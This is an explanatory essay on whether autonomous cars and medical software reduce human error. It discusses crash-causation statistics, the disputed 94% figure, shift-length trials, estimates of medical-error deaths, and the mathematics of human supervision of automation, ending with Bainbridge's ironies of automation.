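# Do autonomous systems reduce human error in transport and healthcare?

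## Human error and four ways to divide a task between person and machine

Autonomous systems are machines and software that carry out tasks people used to do, with little or no human help. In transport, the best known are cars that brake, steer or drive on their own. In healthcare, they include software that checks prescriptions or reads medical images. Supporters say these systems can eliminate errors caused by fatigue, distraction and lapses of attention. Critics usually object that people stop watching a machine that is nearly always right, so they miss its occasional mistakes.

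Whether autonomous systems reduce human error depends on the system, because the word "autonomous" covers systems that give the human very different jobs. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency leaves the rest of the driving to the driver. A car that steers itself down a motorway leaves the driver to watch over it. A taxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to make errors or catch them. Good results with emergency braking are therefore weak evidence about how well the motorway system reduces error.

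### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A human error is an action or omission by a person that departs from what the task required, whatever conditions led to it. A nurse who gives the wrong dose at the end of a double shift has made an error, even if the rota was the main cause. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) cites an estimate that 60–80 percent of accidents across industries involve human error, and adds that the figure does not show who is to blame. It distinguishes active errors, which people at the front line make and whose effects appear almost at once, from latent errors, such as poor design or bad management decisions, which can go unnoticed for years. Taking the driver out of a car removes the driver's active errors but leaves the latent errors of the people who designed and run the car.

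The standard classification of errors comes from the psychologist James Reason. In a slip or a lapse, the person has the right plan but carries it out badly. A slip is a wrong action that an observer could see, while a lapse is a failure of memory. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. The Institute of Medicine gives an example of a slip and a mistake, either of which can kill the patient. A doctor makes a slip by picking the right drug but writing 10 mg instead of 1 mg, and a mistake by picking the wrong drug because the diagnosis is wrong.

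The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and lapses, and may go unnoticed for long periods. For example, if a doctor prescribes a tenfold overdose through a slip, a simple automatic check can find it because the dose is outside the drug's normal range. But if the doctor misdiagnoses the patient and prescribes a normal dose of the wrong drug, the prescription will pass any check that lacks the correct diagnosis.

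HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes deliberate rule-breaking as a violation rather than an error, because errors are unintended. The definition given above is broader and covers both, since a driver who speeds on purpose also departs from what the task required. Crash statistics include the collision either way.

### What fatigue and distraction do

Fatigue and distraction mainly produce slips and lapses, and the evidence is stronger for fatigue. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on healthy adults who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. On simple attention tests, sleep loss worsened lapses by 0.78 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.96), a large effect. ("Lapse" here means a missed or very late response to a signal, which is narrower than Reason's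 lapse of memory.) The accuracy of reasoning fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

Lim and Dinges do not show that tired people judge well. They left out studies of decision-making because their outcomes were too different to combine, and a laboratory reasoning test is very different from diagnosing a patient at four in the morning.

Much of the evidence on distraction is self-reported by staff. In *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care*, 43 of 45 care-home staff named interruptions as a cause of errors on the drug round, while two named insufficient knowledge of the medication. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors described 105 of their own prescribing errors, and slips were the most common kind. However, people may find it easier to admit a slip than ignorance. *Task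 errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by observing doctors directly, and found the association in its title for prescribing errors. Yet the review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* found just one study that tied interruptions to higher error rates; most of the work it covered showed heavier mental workload and delay. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* interrupted doctors in the middle of a diagnosis and could not show that this did any harm.

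So a machine that never tires has its clearest advantage against slips and lapses. These are also the hardest errors to remove through training. HSE notes that they occur in well-practised work that no longer needs concentration, and that training cannot eliminate them but better design reduces them. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's regulator, the HSA, gives driving as its example of such work. Freedom from fatigue is not enough to prevent mistakes, because the machine has to judge the situation better than the person would. Only a comparison of their judgements can show whether it does.

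### Four arrangements

The table shows four ways to divide a task, according to who does the work and who is supposed to notice when it goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Driving | Medicine | Who should catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A driver in a car with no assistance | A doctor who writes a prescription on paper | The person, or someone nearby, such as a pharmacist |
| Person with a backstop | Automatic emergency braking | A drug-interaction alert | The machine catches the person's error |
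| Supervised automation | A car that steers and controls its speed while the driver watches | Software that drafts the reading of a scan for a radiologist to correct | The person catches the machine's error |
| Unsupervised automation | A taxi with no driver | Eye-screening software that issues a result without a clinician looking at the photograph | No person, before the action takes effect |

A backstop and supervised automation can look alike because both put a person and a machine on the same task, and in both an error by one should do harm only if the other misses it. The difference is that a backstop monitors for faults while a person does the task, whereas in supervised automation the person monitors the machine. The main dispute about supervised systems is whether people are any good at this kind of monitoring. HSE's list of common pitfalls in safety planning includes the assumption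 that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act on it immediately.

"No person" in the last row needs some qualification. The system may check itself, and people may review its records afterwards. A driverless car may also have remote assistance, meaning staff elsewhere who give it advice or confirmation but don't steer it or approve each turn of the wheel.

### From Level 2 to Level 4

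Car makers and regulators describe driving systems with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions, which does not yet exist. The scale classifies systems that do part or all of the driving for a sustained period. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains that automatic emergency braking is not among the higher levels because it acts only for a moment.

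The most important step is from Level 2 to Level 4. A Level 2 system, or partial automation, combines functions such as lane centering and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead. With these systems, including Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. A Level 4 system needs no human driver, but it operates only within set limits, such as one city or certain weather. Level 3 is an awkward middle level because the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when alerted.

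Level 4 describes what a car can do, which is not always how a company is using it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, covers 736 crashes and minor contacts involving Level 4 vehicles in the United States between 2021 and 2024. In 247 of them, the vehicle had a driver inside, as it may while a company is still developing and testing its system. Those cars belong under supervised automation, whatever their level. Mueller also warns against assuming that a higher level means a safer car.

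Medical systems can be divided in a similar way, by whether a clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, risk scores, diagnoses or recommendations and leaves the decision to the clinician. An autonomous medical system issues the result or changes the treatment without this review.

Decision support spans two rows of the table. A drug-interaction alert is a backstop, since the doctor has already chosen the drug. A program that proposes a diagnosis before the doctor has formed a view is closer to supervised automation, because the doctor's job has become checking. The categories can also be hard to tell apart in use. A radiologist who signs fifty machine-drafted readings without opening the images is still, on paper, the person who decides, and so is the driver of a Level 2 car who is looking at a phone.

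### Counts, exposure and benchmarks

Showing that any of these arrangements reduces error requires comparing its error rate with a human benchmark, the rate for people in comparable conditions. Calculating an error rate requires a count of errors and a measure of exposure (how much opportunity there was to make them).

Errors are hard to count because most do no harm and leave no trace, so researchers often count something more visible, such as crashes or injured patients. The review *What is an error?* (2000) found that the medical literature defined errors as failed processes, whether or not they caused harm, but only a few studies had measured them. New software can also change the count. If a hospital installs a program that logs every wrong dose, its recorded errors may rise in the first month only because nobody wrote them down before.

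Exposure usually means miles for cars, and patients or prescriptions for medicine. Ten errors in 100 prescriptions is a worse record than 20 in 1,000. The miles compared also have to be of the same kind. Teoh and colleagues compared human drivers with the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo's cars did not use motorways in the study period, so the researchers removed motorway crashes and miles from the human figures. They could not match the time of day, because the human mileage data did not include it. They could make the comparison only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, because a crash rate cannot be calculated without mileage.

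The count and the benchmark must also use the same reporting threshold. Suppose a robotaxi fleet and a group of human drivers each cover 10 million miles in the same city. The law requires the fleet to report every contact, even a scraped bumper, and it reports 40. Police records show 30 crashes for the human drivers. The fleet's rate appears a third higher, at 4 per million miles against 3. But only 10 of the fleet's contacts were serious enough for anyone to call the police, so on the police threshold its rate is 1 per million miles against the humans' 3. If the human drivers also had 60 scrapes that they never reported, counting every contact gives 4 per million miles for the fleet and 9 for the humans.

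The invented numbers are plausible. For most of the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, American companies had to report any physical contact involving a Level 4 vehicle, whereas the usual reporting threshold for human drivers is about $1,000 of damage (Arizona's is $300). The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 78% of the 736 incidents too minor to report. They acknowledge that this test is subjective, but it also accounts for human drivers' failure to report some crashes that they should. They cite an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police.

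It also matters which humans the system is compared with. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison as one with a "representative benchmark fleet". Its recommendations come from a group that included staff of Waymo and its then rival Cruise, as well as academics and insurers. A representative group of drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a system can beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The paper treats comparisons with how people do drive and with how well a person could drive as equally legitimate, and cautions that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a system safe. The choice is just as open in medicine, where eye-screening software might do worse than a specialist and still be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise have had no examination.

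### Three positions

People who disagree about autonomous systems tend to take one of three positions. The first is that people cause so many of the errors that it is safest to take them out of the task wherever a machine performs better. The second is that machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so a person should stay in charge to watch and correct them. The third is that automation mostly moves errors from the driver or clinician to the designers, the remote staff and the person left to supervise.

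## The case for taking people out of the task

The argument for handing over a task wherever a machine does it better starts from human limits. A driver gets sleepy on a long motorway at night, and a doctor twenty hours into a shift misreads a chart. Software does not tire, drink or look at a phone. The sensors of a driverless car cover the road ahead, behind and to both sides at once, while a driver has to turn their head. When engineers fix a fault, they can send the fix to every car in the fleet, whereas each new driver has to learn from scratch how a car behaves on ice. (A new fault can reach every car in the same way.)

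People have long been told to take care, but many still do things they know are dangerous. Macek (2026), in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, cites a 2023 survey in which 19.5% of American adults admitted that, in the previous 30 days, they had driven when so tired that they struggled to keep their eyes open. Supporters can argue that if human attention is the weak part, the surest remedy is to automate the task so that safety no longer depends on it.

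American officials and car companies have made this case for years. On its website, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, traced the promise of automated vehicles to "one critical and tragic fact": 94% of serious crashes are due to human error, as Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* documents. Elaine Chao used the same figure to promote the technology when she was transportation secretary. *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (Bellon, 2020) reports that General Motors called self-driving cars a key part of reaching "zero crashes", and that Jack Weast of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, said crashes "will never be zero until we have no more human drivers on the ...".

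A more recent version of the argument relies on crash data. Teoh and colleagues reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Jonathan Adkins of GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices, then objected that people expect the machines to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" of more than 36,000 American deaths a year.

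In medicine, the best-known advocates focus more on judgement than on tiredness. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in *Do We Need Doctors or Algorithms?* (2012) that patients would eventually not need the average doctor. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within about five years. He has since accepted that his timing was wrong. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed more cautiously, in a 2025 *New York Times* essay, that software handle some cases alone and doctors take the rest.

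Better judgement and tirelessness are separate advantages. How much tirelessness helps depends on how many errors come from tiredness and inattention, and the 94% figure is a poor guide to that.

### What the 94% figure counts

The figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which NHTSA ran from 2005 to 2007. Its researchers monitored police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene, then examined the vehicles and interviewed drivers and witnesses. The estimates are based on about 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent some 2.2 million. Every crash happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, involved an ambulance response and left at least one car or other light vehicle that needed towing.

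For each crash, researchers reconstructed the chain of events. They identified the "critical event" that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. They then normally assigned one "critical reason", which was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that they assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. They could not settle on a reason in the remaining 2%.

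The choice of critical reason can determine whether a crash counts as driver error. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres that lost its grip in heavy rain as the driver tried to overtake. The researcher recorded a driver error, driving too fast for the conditions. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) presents a similar crash from the same survey, in which a Toyota with no rear tread skidded on standing water at close to the speed limit. The researcher gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed speed as an associated factor. Only the first crash is therefore included in the 94% attributed to drivers. NHTSA acknowledges that the choice can be subjective.

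Among the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved a recognition error, meaning the driver failed to notice something in time. Another 33% involved a decision error, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap in traffic, and 11% involved a performance error, such as oversteering in a skid. In 7%, the driver was not functioning, most often because of sleep. The rest involved other or unknown errors.

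The 2008 report gives a finer breakdown, from which we can identify the errors a tireless machine would avoid. Distractions inside the car account for 10.7% of driver-assigned crashes, distractions outside it for 3.8%, daydreaming and similar inattention for 3.2%, and sleep for another 3.2%. Together, these make up about a fifth of all crashes in the survey. A further 20.3% of driver-assigned crashes came from "inadequate surveillance", where the driver did not look, or looked and did not see. If all-round sensors prevented all of those as well, the total would rise to nearly two-fifths of crashes, which is a large share but far below 94%.

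When NHTSA first published the figure, it warned that a critical reason is not the cause of the crash and does not assign fault. It later ignored this warning on its own website. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and issues recommendations, called on the Department of Transportation to stop using the number (Automotive Fleet, *Nation's Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat*, 2022). In posts that Vice quoted, she wrote that it persuades the public that nothing can be done and "provides cover" for the road planners, engineers, car makers and employers who share responsibility for safety.

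A hypothetical crash from Streetsblog USA illustrates her point. A driver is going 40 mph on a road that has a 30 mph limit but was designed for 40. He takes a wide, fast corner at night and kills a pedestrian on a badly lit crossing. The critical reason would be his failure to give way. A tighter corner or a street light might still have saved the pedestrian, and would cost much less than replacing every driver.

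The 94% came from the survey, so Vice goes too far in calling it "made up". Older studies gave similar results. Smith, in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, lists estimates of 90–93% from 1979, 95% from 1980 and 99% from 2001. But the figure does not measure the share of crashes that automation would prevent. A driverless car on bald tyres can still skid in the rain, and automation might prevent some crashes outside the 94%. In one of NHTSA's cases, a driver went through a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered, and the researcher blamed the sign. A car with a stored map of the junction might have stopped.

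### A third of crashes, or nearly three-quarters

In 2020, IIHS researchers used the same survey to ask a more useful question: how many crashes would a car avoid just because it sees better than a person and is never drunk or asleep? Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back through more than 5,000 cases. They did not stop at a single critical reason, and recorded all the driver-related factors in each crash under five headings:

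- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or failing to recognise a hazard in time
- predicting, such as misjudging what another road user would do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as a clumsy swerve
- incapacitation, by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

The researchers then assumed that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. They counted a crash as preventable if it involved an incapacitated driver (10%) or if sensing errors were the only driver-related factor (23%), for a total of 33%. They included crashes in which a driver was both distracted and speeding in the other 67%, because a speeding car may still hit something it has detected.

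IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) uses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 to show that a car can detect a hazard and still fail to avoid it. The system had trouble identifying her at first. Even after it did, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car and did not take the right evasive action. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues expect automation to eliminate crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but doubt that it will prevent many of those for which no driver is directly responsible.

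The industry disagreed with IIHS about reckless driving. PAVE (2020), a coalition that includes self-driving companies, replied that designers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It said IIHS blamed those behaviours for 38% of crashes. Adding them to the 34% that PAVE started from as the preventable share gives 72%. PAVE used 34% because the first version of the analysis, which Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* summarised, put sensing errors at 24%. PAVE also dismissed the worry that passengers would ask for faster, riskier driving. In a blog post quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), it said no developer had "even hinted" at offering them the choice.

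PAVE is right that caution is a design decision, and that a machine will keep to a speed limit without the boredom or hurry that can lead people to speed. But 72% is probably too high. The 38% is the sum of crashes that involved speeding (23%) and those that involved illegal manoeuvres (15%), so crashes that involved both were counted twice. In other crashes, the driver also made a bad prediction or botched a swerve, so obeying the law might not have prevented them.

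Obeying the law is not always cautious enough either. IIHS argues that where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor, a safe car would have to go slower than a human driver would, even if the limit allows more. This lengthens journeys, and a company that sells rides has a reason to care about journey times whether or not it gives passengers a "faster" button. PAVE itself accepted that cars might sometimes break traffic rules, but only for safety.

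A sober, patient human could also avoid many of these crashes by driving the same way. But a company can impose this policy on every automated car it runs, which no government has managed with human drivers. Unlike the car's inability to fall asleep, this benefit depends on what the company chooses.

### Drowsy, distracted and drunk drivers

The IIHS figure of one third refers to tow-away crashes, most of which kill nobody. Alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, about 30% of all American road deaths. This is the most reliable of the three estimates because police and hospitals can test for alcohol. Where a test result is missing, NHTSA estimates it statistically from other details of the crash. However, the count includes some deaths that would have happened even if the driver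 had been sober.

Distraction is hard to measure because no blood test can detect it. Police attributed 3,275 deaths and about 8% of fatal crashes to distraction in 2023, but an officer usually has to rely on a witness, phone records or a driver willing to admit it. NHTSA's economists tried to correct for this in their study of the costs of crashes in 2019, and estimated that distraction accounted for 10,546 deaths, or 29% of that year's total. Their estimate is more than three times the police count, so the true share is very uncertain.

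The range for drowsiness is even wider, with NHTSA estimating that it plays a part in 2% to 20% of traffic deaths. Police reports for 2023 recorded 633 deaths in crashes involving drowsy drivers. There is no roadside test for tiredness. Drivers who die can't be interviewed, and, as Macek points out, the impact tends to wake those who survive. Many officers lack the training to recognise the signs, and some states' report forms have nowhere to record them.

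Researchers have tried two ways around the problem, the more direct of which is to film people. One study put cameras in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. Researchers examined the drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes and judged that about 9% of the crashes involved a drowsy driver. The same method suggests that people are drowsy for about 1.6% of ordinary driving, so drowsiness was nearly six times as common just before a crash. But most of these crashes were minor, and the recordings date from 2010 to 2013.

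The other way is to model the missing cases. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024), researchers took records from NHTSA's in-depth crash investigators, who had been unable to establish whether the driver was attentive in 41% of cases, or in 83% where the driver had died. The researchers used the known cases to learn how drowsiness goes with such details as the time of day, the driver's age and the type of crash. They then applied those patterns to every fatal crash in the country that involved a car or other passenger vehicle. The model puts a drowsy driver in 17.6% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9% to 23.4%. Macek applies that share to all road deaths in 2023 and gets 6,326, ten times the police figure. (General Motors, which sells a system that detects drowsy drivers, supported her report.)

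To check the model, the researchers hid the answers for 40% of the known cases and used it to fill them in. On average, its estimates were almost exactly right. This is somewhat reassuring, but it tests the model only on drivers whose state was known. Drivers who died may have been drowsy more or less often than survivors of otherwise similar crashes.

The three shares can't be added up because they overlap. About a third of the drowsy drivers in the AAA Foundation's estimates had also been drinking, and a drunk driver may be on the phone. Alcohol alone is present in about 30% of road deaths, while incapacitation of every kind accounts for only 10% of the crashes in the IIHS analysis. In the AAA Foundation's findings, fatal drowsy crashes were most common between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., but the crash survey stopped at midnight. A machine that can't get drunk or drowsy could therefore prevent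 a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

### Shorter shifts in hospitals

Researchers have tested the effect of fatigue in hospitals directly by changing doctors' hours and counting their errors. Landrigan and colleagues did this in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), a randomised trial at one Boston hospital. Interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, worked either a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more, or a schedule without these long shifts. Observers followed them and recorded serious errors, those that harmed a patient or could easily have done so.

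Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 without the long shifts, a fall of about a quarter. Serious diagnostic errors fell the most proportionally, from 18.6 to 3.3. This is somewhat surprising, because laboratory evidence shows that sleep loss damages attention far more than reasoning, although reaching a diagnosis also requires a doctor to notice things.

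Sixteen years later, Landrigan led a larger trial called ROSTERS, published as *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020). Six American children's intensive care units used two schedules in random order, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one that capped shifts at 16 hours. Trainee doctors made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule with shorter shifts and 79.0 on the one with longer shifts, although the researchers had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors.

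The likely explanation is workload. A unit that shortens its shifts without hiring enough extra doctors has fewer of them on duty. In ROSTERS, each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter shifts, compared with 6.7 on the long ones. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the increase in errors disappeared. Errors rose at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell at one.

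This adjustment needs some caution because the trial randomised schedules, not workloads, so busier units may have differed in other ways that produced errors. After the adjustment, shorter shifts no longer appeared harmful, but they showed no clear benefit either. The two trials suggest that long shifts can cause many errors, but that a hospital can lose everything it gains from rested doctors by giving each of them more work.

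ROSTERS weakens the claim that fatigue is the main problem, but it also supports the case for machines. Doctors face a trade-off between rest and workload that software largely avoids, because a program that checks doses can do so for nine patients or ninety. This advantage is unrelated to sleep and applies only to the parts of a doctor's job that software can do.

### How many people medical error kills

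Advocates of automation in medicine, like those in transport, often begin with a death toll. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* put deaths from medical error in American hospitals at 44,000 to 98,000 a year. In *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US* (2016), Martin Makary and Michael Daniel put the figure at 251,454, behind only heart disease and cancer. They averaged death rates from four earlier studies and multiplied by the number of hospital admissions in 2013. They wrote partly to complain that American death certificates have no good way to record error.

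Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods set out many of the estimate's serious problems in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2017). The earlier studies were not designed to produce a national death toll, and three of the four identified only a few dozen deaths between them. The estimate also implies that error accounted for more than a third of the roughly 715,000 deaths a year in American hospitals at the time, which is hard to believe.

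Studies that start from deaths and have doctors review each one produce much lower numbers. Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight of these in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) and found that reviewers judged 3.1% of hospital deaths preventable. For the United States, that works out at about 22,000 deaths a year, which would not put medical error among the ten leading causes of death. Roughly 7,000 of those patients had a life expectancy of more than three months.

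These reviews have a weakness too, because the number of deaths judged "preventable" depends heavily on the question reviewers are asked. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked doctors to assess 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but estimated that about 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care.

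The lower estimates are more believable than 251,000, but they don't mean error is a small problem. They leave out deaths at home after a missed diagnosis and all the injuries that patients survive. More importantly, none of these totals separates deaths due to tiredness or a lapse from those due to poor judgement or a badly run ward, so even a correct death toll would not show how many patients a tireless machine could save.

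### What tirelessness is worth on its own

The larger the share of human errors that comes from fatigue, intoxication and lapses of attention, the worse a machine can be at everything else and still reduce errors. Call that share *s*. Suppose a machine makes none of these errors but makes *k* times as many other errors as a person, including any new kinds it introduces. Its total is then *k*(1 − *s*) times the human total. If it is exactly as good as a person at everything else, *k* is 1 and errors fall by a fraction *s*. It reduces errors only if *k* is below 1/(1 − *s*).

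The IIHS analysis suggests an *s* of about a third for crashes, if better sensing counts as part of the machine's advantage. A driverless car could then cause 50% more crashes than people do through bad predictions, decisions and manoeuvres without crashing more often overall. That margin falls to 25% if *s* is a fifth, the figure from the crash survey, which covers only distraction, inattention and sleep. Smith's warning that automation "shifts some error from driver to designer" is a reason not to assume that *k* will be low. Only measured crash rates can show what *k* is, because they reflect both the errors designers introduce and the driver errors automation removes.

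Nobody has a comparable figure for medicine. The 2004 trial implies that about a quarter of serious errors disappeared when exhausted interns worked shorter shifts, but it covered one group of beginners on a punishing schedule. For a well-rested specialist who reads scans in the morning, *s* is presumably much smaller, so a machine that replaced her would have to judge the scans at least nearly as well as she does.

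## The case for a human supervisor and the case against relying on one

Automated systems don't get tired, but they can still be wrong, so the obvious safeguard is to have a person watch them. The argument for this is that people and machines tend to make different errors. A radiologist near the end of a long list of X-rays may miss a small shadow that software would detect, while the software may mistake a label on the film for disease, which a radiologist is unlikely to do. If their errors fall on different cases, each can catch the other's.

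*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people identified birds in photographs. People working alone were right 81% of the time, and the software alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the software's answer before giving their own were right 90% of the time, so they must often have known when to ignore it.

Designers also can't prepare a machine for everything. If a burst water main floods a junction and a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, most drivers understand what she wants, even if they have never been in that situation before. A machine may have no rule or training example that fits.

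### Autopilots and the people who watch them

Airline flying is the best example of human supervision. An autopilot flies most of a typical flight while two pilots monitor it, and fatal accidents have become extremely rare. The table gives the fatal accident rates for four generations of jets, taken from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

| Generation in service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
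|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot's controls can do | 0.04 |

Each rate is a ten-year average, but the years differ. Airbus stops calculating a rate once a generation makes too few flights, so the 2.45 covers the 1970s and the 1.11 covers the years up to the late 2000s. Airbus attributes part of the long decline to regulation, better training and a stronger safety culture. Crew resource management, which teaches crews to share work and speak up about problems, became standard in the 1980s. Only the two newest generations have rates for the same years, and the newer generation's rate is less than a third of the older one's.

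Airbus has an interest in that result, since its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025. It also left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the newest generation's accident rate, but not enough to change the order.

Much of the improvement came from machines that catch pilots' errors, which is a bigger problem for the case for supervision. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent with the jets of the 1980s than with those of the 1960s. Airbus attributes this to better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Losses of control became 91% less frequent with the newest generation, whose computers stop a pilot from pushing the aircraft past its safe limits. Terrain warnings and limits on the controls protect against pilots'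 mistakes, so these gains are weak evidence of how well pilots supervise an autopilot.

No airline flies passengers without pilots, so no one can compare airliners that have pilots with airliners that don't. Airbus also excludes crashes that a pilot causes on purpose, though these are a risk of having someone on board who can override the machine.

The accident rates show that highly automated flight can be very safe when airline pilots supervise it. These pilots work in pairs and practise emergencies in simulators. At cruising height they often have minutes to sort out a problem, whereas a driver supervising a car may have a second or two.

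### When a supervisor reduces errors

Whether a supervisor helps depends on three rates. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. In a share *m*(1 − *c*) of all tasks, the machine makes an error and the supervisor misses it. In a further (1 − *m*)*f*, the machine is right and the supervisor replaces its output with a wrong one. The error rate under supervision is therefore:

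*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

A human supervisor reduces the overall error rate only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If the machine alone errs at rate *m*, and the supervisor corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions, then *mc* must be greater than (1 − *m*)*f*.

Suppose a person working alone gets 2% of tasks wrong, or 2,000 in 100,000, and as a supervisor overrides 0.1% of the machine's correct outputs. The table shows the results for 100,000 tasks with three invented combinations of machine and supervisor.

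| Machine's error rate | Share of its errors caught | Machine errors missed | Errors the supervisor adds | Total with supervisor | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 100 | about 100 | about 200 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 400 | about 100 | about 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 20% | 4,000 | 95 | 4,095 | 5,000 |

With the good machine, an alert supervisor cuts the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.2%. An inattentive one leaves it at 0.5%, which is still a quarter of the 2% rate for a person working alone. With the poor machine, the inattentive supervisor removes some errors, but the pair still errs about 4.1% of the time, twice as often as the person would alone. The supervisor would have to catch about 62% of the machine's errors to get back to 2%. A company could truthfully say that supervision makes this machine safer, even though the hospital or driver would be better off without the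 machine.

A human supervisor can also cause more errors than they prevent when the machine is extremely reliable. A machine with an error rate of 0.05% makes 50 errors in 100,000 tasks. If a supervisor catches all 50 but wrongly overrides 0.1% of the correct outputs, the total rises to about 100. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is often false. Supervision may still be worthwhile if it prevents collisions but causes unnecessary stops.

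A supervisor who repeats every task can improve on their own error rate only if they can tell who is wrong when they and the machine disagree. Suppose they err 2% of the time, independently of the machine. They will find the right answer in 98% of the cases where the machine is wrong, but a wrong answer in 2% of the cases where it is right. If they always trust themselves, the final error rate is 2%, the same as without the machine.

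### Bainbridge's ironies

So far *c* has been a fixed number. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a task makes the supervisor worse at catching and correcting errors. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

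Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. She cited laboratory evidence that even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

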